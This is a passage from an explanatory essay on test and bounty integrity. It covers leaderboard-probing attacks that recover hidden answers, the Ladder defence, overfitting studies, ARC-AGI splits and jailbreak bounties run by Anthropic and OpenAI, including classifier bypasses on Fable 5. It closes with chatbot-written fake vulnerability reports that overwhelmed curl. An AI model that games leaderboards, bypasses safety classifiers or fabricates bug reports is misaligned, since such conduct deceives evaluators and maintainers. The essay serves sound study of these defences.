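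Under that rule, a published test cannot stay reliable, however carefully it was designed. A contest avoids the problem by giving thousands of teams a new task at the same time. Kaggle can run their programs in isolation, and one of the teams will probably find any leak quickly. Mathematicians wrote new problems for the AI Mathematical Olympiad, for example. The Konwinski Prize froze the submitted models for three months, then tested them on software bugs that people had reported in the meantime.

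Under this proposal, other researchers can't repeat a test on fresh questions once the questions are public, so they have to trust the result or run a new contest. Sculley and colleagues accept this drawback. Some would rather judge a model by how well it does real work. Sculley and colleagues reply that if every company runs only its own private trials, the field loses shared knowledge about why models succeed or fail.

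Kaggle has an interest in this conclusion, and its many past leaks are evidence both for and against it. Contests run by competent people leaked repeatedly, but outsiders found many of the leaks because they had a strong incentive to look, which users of an ordinary published test often lack. The argument for fresh tasks and isolated programs is convincing, but it is harder to apply to the leading commercial models. A company would have to either give Kaggle its model or receive the questions over the internet, which counts as a leak under the paper's rule.

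## Learning the hidden answers from leaderboard scores, from 2015

Solvers can learn a little about the hidden answers from each score on a public leaderboard, even if the sponsor has removed every leaked feature from the test data. Suppose a test has 4,000 yes/no questions. A solver submits a list of guesses, gets a score, changes the first guess and submits the list again. If the score rises, the new guess is right, and if it falls, the old one was. By repeating this for each question, the solver would know every answer after 4,001 submissions, without reading the questions.

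Few sponsors would accept 4,001 entries from one team, but a solver can get a misleadingly good score with far fewer.

### Voting with random guesses

In 2015 the computer scientist Moritz Hardt demonstrated a method that uses only random guesses and their scores. The solver submits hundreds of random lists of answers, keeps the ones that score above 50 percent, and combines them by taking the majority answer to each question. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) analyses the same attack mathematically.

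On a 4,000-question test with equal numbers of yes and no answers, a random list gets about 2,000 right. The lists that do better than this get about 2,025 right on average, or 50.6 percent. Their advantage is tiny, but they make different mistakes, so the vote partly cancels those mistakes out, as blending did in the Netflix Prize.

A list that scores below 50 percent is just as useful, because the solver can reverse all its answers. Suppose the solver makes k tries on n questions and reverses the losing lists. Each list then answers any given question correctly with probability of about 1/2 + 0.40/√n. Across all k lists, right votes outnumber wrong ones by an average of 0.80k/√n, and luck typically shifts that margin by about √k. Dividing the average margin by the typical shift gives 0.80√(k/n), so the public accuracy of the majority vote is about

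Φ(0.80√(k/n))

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than x standard deviations above its average. With 700 tries on 4,000 questions, 0.80√(k/n) is about 0.33, and the public accuracy is about 63 percent. On fresh questions the same method gets 50 percent, because the scores contained no information about them.

Rounding the scores does little to stop this attack. Blum and Hardt prove that it works as long as the displayed score is within about 1/√n of the real one, where n is the number of questions. For 4,000 questions, that is 1.6 percentage points. Kaggle was rounding to five decimal places, which is far more precise than the attack requires.

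A score of 63 percent would not be competitive if legitimate entries were scoring 90, so a serious attacker would start from a reasonably good entry. Hardt simulated such an attack on the Heritage Health Prize, a two-year Kaggle contest with a $3 million prize pool. He started with two sets of predictions and made random mixtures, taking each prediction from one set or the other. He kept the mixtures that scored better than the average of the two originals, then combined them by vote. Within 700 submissions, close to the 671 that one real team made, this reduced the error from 0.462 to 0.452, enough to climb from 146th place to sixth on the public leaderboard.

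Hardt didn't have the contest's answers, so he simulated plausible ones, and he warned readers not to treat the figures as definitive. The attack would not have won money, because the prizes depended on the private leaderboard.

### Reading answers from the log-loss

*Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2018) describes a way to find the exact answers, a few at a time, in contests scored by *log-loss*. Solvers give a probability for each possible answer, and the penalty for each case is minus the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the true answer. The score is the average penalty, so a perfect score is zero.

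Suppose a test consists of two X-ray images, and a solver puts the chance of a fracture at 90 percent in the first and 60 percent in the second. Each possible pair of answers produces a different score:

| First image | Second image | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fracture | Fracture | 0.31 |
| Fracture | No fracture | 0.51 |
| No fracture | Fracture | 1.41 |
| No fracture | No fracture | 1.61 |

If the leaderboard shows 0.51, the solver knows that only the first image has a fracture. On a longer test, the solver can give every possible answer an equal chance for all the other images, then subtract the known amount these images add to the total penalty.

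Whitehill tried this in a 2017 Kaggle contest on cervical cancer screening that offered $100,000 in prizes. Solvers had to sort images into three categories, and during the first stage Kaggle reported the log-loss on all 512 test images. Whitehill usually worked out the categories of six images at a time, which meant distinguishing 729 possible combinations of answers from a single score. Seven images would have had 2,187 combinations, and he could not find probabilities to submit that would keep their scores far enough apart to distinguish.

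After 98 submissions he had all 512 answers and a perfect log-loss of 0.00000, without training a program or downloading the training images. He came fourth out of 848, behind others who had reached the same score earlier, honestly or not.

The final ranking used a larger test set, and Whitehill fell to 225th because he had given every category equal probability for each new image. He still finished ahead of more than 600 teams, which must be partly because the 512 images he had already solved made up a quarter of the final test. He rightly recommends that sponsors base the final ranking only on cases that have never contributed to a public score.

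More often, the public leaderboard covers only part of the test data, and solvers do not know which part. Whitehill simulated an attack on 2,048 cases, of which the leaderboard used 512. On average, about 94 percent of the answers he inferred were correct when scores were reported to five decimal places, but only 48 percent when they were reported to two. Blind guessing would get 33 percent. Rounding is therefore a much better defence against this attack than against random voting. Checking the cases four at a time would also take at least 512 submissions, or more than three months at five a day.

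### Submission limits and the Ladder

Kaggle protects the public leaderboard mainly by limiting how often each team can submit. The cancer contest allowed five submissions a day, so Whitehill needed at least 20 days. On the 4,000-question test, someone who submitted five random lists a day for 60 days, or 300 in total, would reach about 59 percent, compared with 63 percent for 700 tries.

Whitehill points out that a solver can easily get around a daily submission limit by opening several accounts. Limits also give honest solvers fewer chances to find out which of their ideas work.

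Blum and Hardt proposed changing what the leaderboard shows instead. Their algorithm, the Ladder, keeps a record of each team's best displayed error and uses a fixed margin, η:

1. Calculate the new entry's error on the public test data.
2. If it is lower than the team's best displayed error by more than η, display the new error, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise, display the old error again.

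Suppose the margin is one percentage point. A team's first entry gets 20.4 percent of the answers wrong, so the leaderboard shows 20 percent. Its second entry gets 19.5 percent wrong, which is better but not by enough, so the leaderboard still shows 20. The third gets 18.7 percent wrong, and the leaderboard shows 19.

The random-vote attack depends on seeing which lists score slightly better than chance, and the Ladder hides nearly all of that information because most submissions leave the displayed error unchanged. On a 4,000-question test, an attacker whose displayed error is 50 percent needs a list with an error below 49 percent to change it. About one random list in ten does that well. After that, the attacker needs an error below 48 percent, which about one list in 175 achieves, and then one below 47 percent, which fewer than one in 13,000 achieves.

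Blum and Hardt measure a leaderboard's reliability by the largest gap that ever appears between the displayed score and the true quality of the best entry so far. With ordinary score release, an attacker can push this gap up to roughly

√(k/n)

With the Ladder and a suitable margin, it is very unlikely to exceed roughly

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

Both expressions leave out constant factors, so they are more useful for showing how the error grows than for predicting its size. If an attacker goes from 100 submissions to 10,000 on a test with 4,000 questions, the first expression becomes ten times as large, while the second rises by only about 11 percent. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than roughly √(log(k)/n), so another method may improve on the Ladder, but none can remove the problem entirely.

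Choosing a margin in advance is difficult because one that is sensible early in a contest may be too large once the leaders are competing over tiny improvements. A second version of the Ladder sets the margin automatically. The program compares each new entry with the team's best earlier entry on every test case, and displays a new score only if the average improvement is larger than the variation that luck would typically produce. The margin shrinks as the entries become more similar.

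Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own system. Only a few places in the top ten changed, and the differences were not statistically significant. This shows that the Ladder would not have distorted an honest contest, but also that this contest hardly needed protection. The 200 teams averaged about nine submissions each. On a yes/no test with the same 3,600 public cases, nine random lists would raise an attacker's score from 50 to only about 51.6 percent.

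The Ladder is weaker when the test set is small. In *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) focused on medical contests, which may have data on only a few hundred patients. They simulated 120 patients with 1,000 measurements each, none of which had any real connection to the outcome, and split the patients into three groups of about 40 for training, the public leaderboard and the final test.

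The attacker builds 1,000 simple prediction models, each using one measurement, and submits them one at a time. The last model to change the displayed score must match the public answers unusually well by chance. The attacker keeps its measurement, tries adding each of the others in turn, and again keeps the one that last changed the score. After ten rounds, the public error was about 0.4, on a scale where always predicting the average outcome scores 1. The expected error on the final test was still close to 1.

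The attack required nearly 10,000 submissions, so an ordinary submission limit would have prevented it. Chaibub Neto and colleagues also proposed adding noise to the Ladder's displayed scores, which makes it harder to tell which entry caused a change. The noise has to be fairly large to work, and an attacker can remove it by submitting the same entry many times and averaging the results. A sponsor would therefore still need to limit submissions or reject repeated ones, but with the noise the limit could be higher, perhaps 30 or 300 submissions instead of three.

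Few contests seem to have used the Ladder in its first few years. In 2018, Whitehill did not know of any that had, though he thought it could have stopped his own attack.

### Little overfitting in 120 contests

Kaggle normally splits test cases at random into public and private sets, so entries that solvers tuned to the public cases should do worse on the private ones. If leaderboards are so easy to exploit, this gap should often be large. In 2019, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues tested this on 120 Kaggle contests with at least 1,000 submissions each, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*.

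Roelofs and colleagues examined 34 contests scored by accuracy in more detail. In all but one, public and private scores stayed close across the whole set of submissions. Entries that improved on the public data generally improved by a similar amount on the private data.

Overfitting might be concentrated among the leaders, so the study also analyzed the top tenth of submissions by public score separately. In one of the four largest contests, on predicting which insurance policies customers would buy, these submissions scored about one percentage point higher on the public data than on the private data. In another, on speech recognition, they did slightly better on the private data. Two of the four contests had almost no gap.

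A third test compared each gap with the gaps that random splitting would produce. Large gaps were more common than expected, particularly among the best entries, while each team's first submission came closest to the random pattern. This may be a sign of real but slight overfitting, since a first submission cannot have benefited from earlier scores. But similar programs also tend to make similar mistakes, which could produce some of the same pattern. The insurance contest had nearly 200,000 test cases, so even a trivial gap there would be statistically significant.

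The contests with large gaps usually had something wrong with their test data. Roelofs and colleagues list one with only 90 public test cases and another with 209. A contest on decoding brain recordings had about 4,000 cases, but they came from just seven people. The organisers had split the cases by person instead of at random, so a program could do well on the people in the public set and badly on the others. The organisers of a contest on detecting the type of surface a robot was driving on confirmed that their split had not been properly random either.

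Sculley and colleagues, who argue for using contests to test AI models, write that these results deeply surprised them. They also cite a study of ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that researchers had used as a test for years. The models' ranking on new pictures was very similar to their ranking on the old ones. Bönisch and Losaria found a small average gap, but this is weaker evidence because they measured it as a share of the range between the best and worst public scores. One very low score can widen that range and make the typical gap look small.

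The meta-analysis doesn't contradict the attacks, because most contestants were not trying to extract hidden answers. A random-vote attacker submits lists that are useless on new data and uses the scores to choose between them. An ordinary contestant submits programs that have learned something from the training data, and often has good reasons to expect an improvement before seeing the score. If one attacker had sent as many random lists as the insurance contest received submissions (24,532) to a yes/no test with the same number of public cases, the formula would give a public accuracy of about 70 percent, which is 20 points too high. The actual gap among the contest's leaders was about one point.

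Another explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that many solvers may already use the leaderboard as if it were a Ladder. A team that keeps a new version only when it is clearly better than the last won't fit its program to tiny fluctuations. Contestants also have little to gain from a high public score when the private leaderboard decides the prize. Whitehill suggests that even a temporary high rank might attract an employer, but that is a much weaker incentive than prize money.

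Roelofs and colleagues go further than their evidence supports when they question whether limiting the reuse of test data makes results more reliable at all. Kaggle limited submissions and hid the private scores, so the study can't show how contestants would have behaved without those rules. It is good evidence that honest solvers rarely overfit much under Kaggle's conditions, but poor evidence about an automated solver that can submit thousands of entries and is rewarded for the public score itself.

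A one-point error would not stop a sponsor from recognising a useful program, but it might easily be larger than the difference between first and second place, and so affect who wins the prize. Roelofs and colleagues chose not to study changes in rank because luck alone can reorder contestants with nearly equal scores.

### Ten thousand scores on 100 puzzles

The ARC Prize contests had a very small test set, one of the conditions that worried Roelofs and colleagues. The contests use ARC-AGI, a collection of puzzles intended to be easy for people and hard for AI systems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

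Four contests between 2020 and 2024 used the same 100 private puzzles to score contestants' programs while the contests were still running. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which introduced a new version of the test, estimates that contestants received about 10,000 of these scores and warns of a substantial risk that programs had become tuned to the puzzles.

Contestants could not copy Whitehill's method directly, because they submitted programs and never saw the private puzzles. But a team could learn from its scores what kinds of puzzles the set contained. If it added a routine for mirror images and its score rose by three points, it would know that mirror images were worth working on further.

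Luck was also a serious problem with only 100 puzzles. Suppose a team writes 100 versions of a program, each of which would solve half of all such puzzles. If the versions succeed and fail independently, the best of them will score about 62 or 63 percent on the private set. Real versions would succeed and fail on many of the same puzzles, so the effect would be smaller, but the team would still tend to pick a lucky one.

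*ARC-AGI-2* presents this as a risk and does not measure how much overfitting took place. Measuring it would have been difficult, because the public puzzles were generally easier than the private ones. A program that did worse on the private set might have been overfitted, or it might have faced harder puzzles.

The new version, released in early 2025, separates live scores from final ones. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), 120 "semi-private" puzzles supply the scores during the contest, and another 120 private puzzles decide the final result. This is essentially Kaggle's system of public and private leaderboards, and the organisers should have adopted it much earlier. Contestants can still tune their programs to the live scores, but doing so won't directly help them win.

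ARC Prize, the organisation behind the contests, also matched the difficulty of the new sets. It expects a system's scores on them to differ by less than one percentage point if there is no overfitting. It now plans to release a new version of the test roughly every year, and it tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores. ARC Prize warns that a shrinking gap can mean systems have overfitted to the semi-private puzzles too. The private set helps because very few people have access to it.

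*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these puzzles, found drops of 10 to 20 percent between public and private results, but only 13 of the 66 papers it covered reported both. Some of the drop in the older results may have occurred because the public puzzles were easier. The survey also found that systems tested on fewer than 100 puzzles averaged 65.6 percent, compared with 38.8 percent for those tested on at least 100. Small tests probably caused some of that difference, though researchers may also have chosen easier puzzles for them.

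One recent system has a much smaller gap. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports a score of 76.11 percent on the 120 public puzzles its developers used for tuning, and 72.9 percent on the semi-private set. The paper presents this as a sign of limited overfitting, which is plausible, but the gap is only about four puzzles. If a system can solve three quarters of all such puzzles, its scores on two random sets of 120 would typically differ by four or five points, although matching the sets for difficulty should reduce this. Each set would need at least 2,400 puzzles, all made by people and tested on volunteers, to bring the typical difference below one point by size alone.

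## Bounties offered on AI systems, from 2021

When a hunter reports a software flaw, the sponsor can usually confirm it by repeating the attack. A fault in an AI model is harder to confirm, because a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. If a prompt gets a dangerous answer one time in 20, a checker who tries it ten times has a 60 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. The checker also has to decide whether an answer is dangerous, which is difficult when parts of it may be in any textbook. Even a clearly bad answer may be a rare slip that reveals little about how the model handles other questions.

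### Twitter's bias bounty

In October 2020, users complained that Twitter's photo-cropping program treated some people unfairly. The program predicted which point in a picture would attract the most attention and cropped around it. Twitter confirmed the problem in its own tests and began showing ordinary photos uncropped in May 2021, as its *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* explains. That summer, Twitter offered a bounty to outsiders who could find further harms in the program.

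Twitter gave entrants the model and the cropping code, and four judges helped to score the entries against a rubric posted on HackerOne. The contest opened on 30 July, and Twitter announced the winners on 8 August. The prizes totalled $7,000, according to Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021). The winning entry showed that the cropping program favoured slim, young, feminine faces with light or warm skin. The next two entries showed a bias against people with white or grey hair and a preference for English over Arabic script, according to Platformer's *How Twitter got research right*.

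Other people could repeat these measurements by running the model. But the judges also had to decide whether a bias against grey hair was worse than one against Arabic script, which no test data could settle. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* criticized Twitter for opening up a relatively unimportant program instead of the one that orders users' timelines. The criticism was fair, especially since Twitter had already begun phasing out the cropping program.

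### A bias bounty that a program can judge

Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, proposed a bounty that needs no human judges. It works like this:

1. A hunter submits a rule that picks out a group of cases, along with a model that makes fewer errors on that group.
2. A program uses held-out data to estimate the group's share of all cases, μ, and the reduction in its error rate, Δ.
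3. The program accepts the claim if μ × Δ is at least three quarters of a chosen target, ε, and otherwise rejects it.
4. After accepting a claim, the program sends cases in that group to the new model and all other cases to the old one.

Suppose the hypothetical hospital's model misreads 12 percent of all X-rays but 25 percent of children's, and a fifth of the patients are children. A hunter submits a model that misreads only 10 percent of children's X-rays. Using it for children would reduce the overall error by 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03, or three percentage points. If ε is 0.02, the pass mark is 1.5 percentage points, so the program accepts the claim and the overall error falls to 9 percent. A fuller version of the method prevents later claims from noticeably raising the error for a group that an earlier claim has helped.

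Hunters have to submit a better model because some groups are hard for any model. For example, a face recognition program will do badly on covered faces, and a hunter who only pointed this out would not have found a correctable fault. The requirement also excludes people who notice that a model treats them badly but don't know how to train a better one.

The pass mark allows for sampling error, so each accepted claim very probably lowers the true overall error by at least ε/2, which is one percentage point here. The hospital's error starts at 12 percent and can't go below zero, so the hospital will accept at most about 12 claims. Whatever the starting error, the limit is 2/ε, or 100 here. A sponsor that pays in proportion to the improvement can therefore work out its maximum bill in advance.

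Hunters could try to exploit the held-out data by submitting thousands of claims. As with the Ladder, they learn very little from each attempt, because they find out only whether the program accepted the claim. The guarantee still requires a lot of data. For 10,000 claims, a target of 0.02 and 95 percent confidence, the formula gives about 105 million held-out cases, although adding noise to the checks could cut this to about a seventh. Ten times as many claims would need only 18 percent more data.

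An accepted claim is good evidence that the new model is more accurate for that group on data like the held-out data. Globus-Harris and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't correct for a data set that omits typical members of a group or the measurements needed to predict their outcomes. The method could not have been used to judge Twitter's contest unless people had first agreed on the right crop for each photo.

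Small groups are a more serious problem for a method meant to find bias. With a pass mark of 1.5 points, a group that makes up 1 percent of patients can never qualify, even if the old model gets every case in that group wrong and the new one gets them all right. The hospital could halve ε, but it would then need about eight times as much held-out data.

### Anthropic's bounty and public challenge

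AI companies later offered bounties for *jailbreaks*, which are ways of prompting a model that bypass its safeguards. In 2024, Anthropic tested a safeguard called constitutional classifiers. These programs are trained using written rules about allowed and forbidden content, and they check both the user's messages and the model's answers. If an answer starts to look harmful, the classifier stops it.

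*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a *universal jailbreak* as a prompting strategy that gets detailed, harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in a subject. The paper focuses on these because a novice trying to make a weapon would need reliable help with many steps. If a jailbreak worked on each step 60 percent of the time, and the steps were independent, it would work on all ten steps of a process only 0.6 percent of the time. In practice, a jailbreak that works on one step may be more likely to work on the next, so the true figure could be much higher.

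Anthropic received 800 applications for its bounty and invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively participated. They tried to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic offered to pay up to $15,000 per report. To grade an answer, Anthropic compared it with answers from a version of the model without safeguards. One language model listed the main points in those answers, and another counted how many of them appeared in the participant's answer. An answer passed if it scored at least half the unprotected model's average.

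None of the 113 reports passed all ten questions, although nine passed more than six. When Anthropic required about as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report passed more than five.

The grading was easier to beat than the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues found that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggested, partly because long answers could score points through volume alone. The criterion measured the wrong thing, which made the safeguards look weaker than they were.

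Another error had the opposite effect. One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic found that a fault in the system had let through up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the classifier flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count this as a failure of the classifiers. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but the same fault in a public product would still have given an attacker the information.

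The bounty's criterion also didn't cover how the system handled harmless requests. The prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. A system that refused everything would have beaten every hunter, much like the hospital's "no fracture" program. Anthropic reported the problem and built an improved version for questions about chemical weapons. This version refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the model without classifiers. It blocked over 95 percent of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, but the invited hunters had not tested it.

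From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to jailbreak a protected model with eight questions about chemical weapons. Two days in, it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic paid all four, judging one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline.

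| | Invited bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Questions | 10 | 8 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |

The first estimate of hours is uncertain, ranging from about 3,200 to 7,400. Judging the winners also took time. In a post of 9 February quoted by The Decoder (2025), Jan Leike, a researcher at Anthropic, said that someone had passed all eight levels but that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. Four days later, Anthropic announced that someone had found one.

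VentureBeat reported an interface fault that let people advance through the challenge without a jailbreak. Anthropic's account of the results does not mention the fault, so it is unclear how many people benefited. It could have inflated the number of people who reached each level, but it probably didn't affect the prizes, because Anthropic checked the results before paying. Separately, the automatic grader refused to grade about 1 percent of submissions, and Anthropic estimated that running it again would have changed the outcome of 0.26 percent of them.

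### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI opened its first biology bounty in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out computer tasks. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to find one prompt that would get answers to ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), a similar bounty that followed that autumn, offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answers using several prompts.

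In April 2026, OpenAI cut the number of questions to five for GPT-5.5 and limited the bounty to Codex Desktop, its coding app, according to *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). Fewer questions make the criterion easier to meet. A prompt with an independent 60 percent chance of passing each question would pass all five about 8 percent of the time, compared with 0.6 percent for ten. In July, OpenAI made the bounty a permanent private programme and raised the top reward to $50,000, according to *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026).

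OpenAI does not seem to have published how many people entered these bounties, how long they spent or whether anyone won. Without that information, outsiders can't tell why OpenAI offered a larger reward. Jailbreaks might have become harder to find, or OpenAI might have wanted more skilled hunters.

### The dispute over Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers meant to prevent its use in cyberattacks. According to ITPro, the company said an outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours. The company also disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short test.

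Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed the safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify withdrawing a model, and repeated that no tester had found a universal one.

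According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same code. According to Willison (2026), Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report at Anthropic's request and said the company wasn't paying her, also thought the requests were defensive. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

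Anthropic had been right that nobody had reported a universal jailbreak, but the government could not judge from this how serious a narrower one was. Anthropic has since proposed a scale from 0 to 4 for jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could learn of it. Reviewers may raise the calculated score but not lower it.

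The first factor can make the same output more or less serious over time. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the software flaw Log4Shell would have been severe in December 2021, when nobody else could find it. Today it would score zero because ordinary scanning tools detect the flaw. This is a sensible way to measure the harm a jailbreak adds, but it means that if one company releases a model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of every other company's models score as less severe.

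### What a developer can claim when nobody wins

As with other unclaimed bounties, a lack of winners proves little unless the search was likely to find a fault if one existed. It can still help estimate how much effort a jailbreak takes to find. If hunters find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate, 1,000 hours without one shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the average is at least about 330 hours per jailbreak. Two people working full time would put in 330 hours in about a month. This minimum applies to attackers only if they are no more skilled than the hunters.

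The developer can fairly claim that a given number of people spent a given number of hours trying to get a particular version to answer particular questions, and that none found a universal jailbreak. It should also publish the partial successes. Simon Willison, a software developer, objected that Anthropic's first bounty focused on a single universal jailbreak, when one that worked on only some of the questions would still have exposed a worrying gap. Anthropic did pay for partial successes and report them, so his objection applies more to its headline claim than to its results. The announcement should also give the share of harmless requests that the system refuses, because without it readers can't tell whether the system is safe or merely unhelpful.

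### What outsiders find, and what limits them

Anthropic's experience is good evidence that outsiders find faults that a company's own tests miss. In its automated tests of the improved classifiers, no single technique got the model to answer all ten questions, and Sharma and colleagues took this as a sign that the classifiers protected against universal jailbreaks. Within weeks, a member of the public had found a technique that got answers to all eight questions in the challenge. The first bounty also exposed the 128-token fault, which a test of the classifiers alone would have missed. Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards after government, private and internal testers had spent thousands of hours on them.

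0DIN, an outside bounty operator, claims it already had 11 ways past Fable 5's safeguards when the Amazon report made headlines. It has a commercial interest in saying so, and without knowing how severe the 11 were, nobody can compare them with Anthropic's findings.

Invitation lists reduce these benefits, since an unusual approach may come from someone without the right credentials. Narrow scope also limits what a bounty can find. One confined to Codex Desktop can't reveal a fault that occurs only in ChatGPT. The GPT-5.5 bounty also required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement, according to ThreatCluster's *OpenAI Launches Bio Bug Bounty for GPT-5.5 to Enhance AI Safety*. If OpenAI and a participant disagree about whether a jailbreak counts, the agreement may prevent the participant from asking anyone else to judge it. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) discusses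 a related concern, that companies running their own bias bounties have a conflict of interest and little incentive to act on the findings.

Some of this secrecy is justified. Publishing a working jailbreak for questions about biological weapons could help the people the safeguards are meant to stop, and a company has to be careful about whom it pays to look for one. Anthropic has partly addressed the problem by letting other organisations test its safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank British and American government institutes and the research group FAR.AI for testing versions of its next classifiers.

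A company can keep methods secret and still publish results. Anthropic published the number of participants, their hours, the payments and the partial successes without publishing a usable jailbreak, and OpenAI could do the same.

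## AI-written vulnerability reports, 2024 to 2026

While AI companies were paying people to attack their models, other people were using similar models to write reports for ordinary bug bounties. False reports used to take some effort to write, which limited how many a sponsor had to read, but with a chatbot they take almost none.

The best-documented case is curl, a free program and software library for transferring data over the internet. It has an estimated 30 billion installations, including in cars, phones and games consoles. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, and a small team of maintainers read the vulnerability reports themselves.

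### The end of curl's bounty

curl opened its bounty on HackerOne in April 2019 and offered between $500 for a minor flaw and $10,000 for a critical one. Over almost seven years, the bounty led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000. About one report in six used to be real, Stenberg said in a talk that Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, describes. Once AI-written reports took over in 2025, it was more like one in 20 or 30.

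In May 2025, someone claimed to have found a new attack on the way curl handles HTTP/3, a web protocol. The report described a function that did not exist in curl, and it came with a demonstration and the output of a fake debugging session. It looked credible, and Stenberg admits that he spent far too long on it.

Stenberg tried several ways to deter such reporters. A form asked them to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. Bans failed because a banned user could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. He finally announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026) that the rewards would stop on 31 January. According to curl's new policy, a bounty "gives people too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith" (quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche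 of AI slop*).

### Why cheap reports overwhelm a human checker

A hunter who cares only about money will send a report if the chance of a reward, multiplied by its size, exceeds the cost of writing the report. If the reward is $500, a report that takes $200 worth of work is worth sending only if it has at least a 40 percent chance of being right. If a chatbot can write the report for $1, a one in 500 chance is enough. At that cost, a one in 10,000 chance is enough for a $10,000 reward.

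The sponsor's costs have not fallen in the same way. Turso, a database company that closed its own bounty in May 2026, said that a worthless report took its sender perhaps a minute but took up hours of Turso's time, according to IT Brew's *Is AI decimating the bug bounty industry?*. If one report in 500 won a $500 reward, a hunter who spent $1 on each report could expect to break even. If each report took two hours to check, the sponsor would spend 1,000 hours to find that one flaw.

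The sponsor has to read an average of 1 ÷ (confirmed rate) reports to find one real flaw, or about seven reports at 15 percent and 20 at 5 percent. At two hours per report, the time needed to find a flaw rises from about 13 hours to 40. The increase would matter little if software could check each report in a second, but curl's maintainers had to review the reports themselves alongside their other work.

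### Better reports, but more of them

curl tried taking reports on GitHub, a site for sharing code, but returned to HackerOne in March 2026, still without offering money. By April the invented flaws had almost vanished. The confirmed rate was back to 15 or 16 percent, according to Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, although almost every report now involved AI. Reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, which was itself more than double the rate in earlier years.

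A hypothetical project received 100 reports in 2024 and then followed roughly the same course. Checking each report takes two hours, and fixing and announcing each real flaw takes another ten.

| | Reports a year | Confirmed rate | Real flaws | Total hours | Hours per real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 | 15% | 15 | 350 | 23 |
| 2025 | 200 | 5% | 10 | 500 | 50 |
| Spring 2026 | 400 | 15% | 60 | 1,400 | 23 |

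By 2026 each real flaw takes no more work to handle than it did in 2024, but the project has four times as much work in total. The table leaves out reports of ordinary bugs with no effect on security, which made up about 43 percent of curl's reports in 2026 and often need fixing too.

This explains why the maintainers needed a break just as the reports were improving. In *curl summer of bliss*, Stenberg (2026) announced that curl would accept no vulnerability reports in July, except from customers with paid support contracts. *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that nobody bought a contract to get around the pause and that no emergency came up. The maintainers went back to reviewing new features and took some holiday. Stenberg doubted that attackers had gained an advantage but could not yet rule it out.

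Stenberg had expected many saved-up reports in August. The first came within 30 minutes of reopening, but only seven arrived that week, and the team had confirmed one of them by the weekend, according to his weekly emails of August 2026. But in October curl brought forward a release to fix one serious flaw and 21 lesser ones, and Stenberg was again writing about an avalanche of reports.

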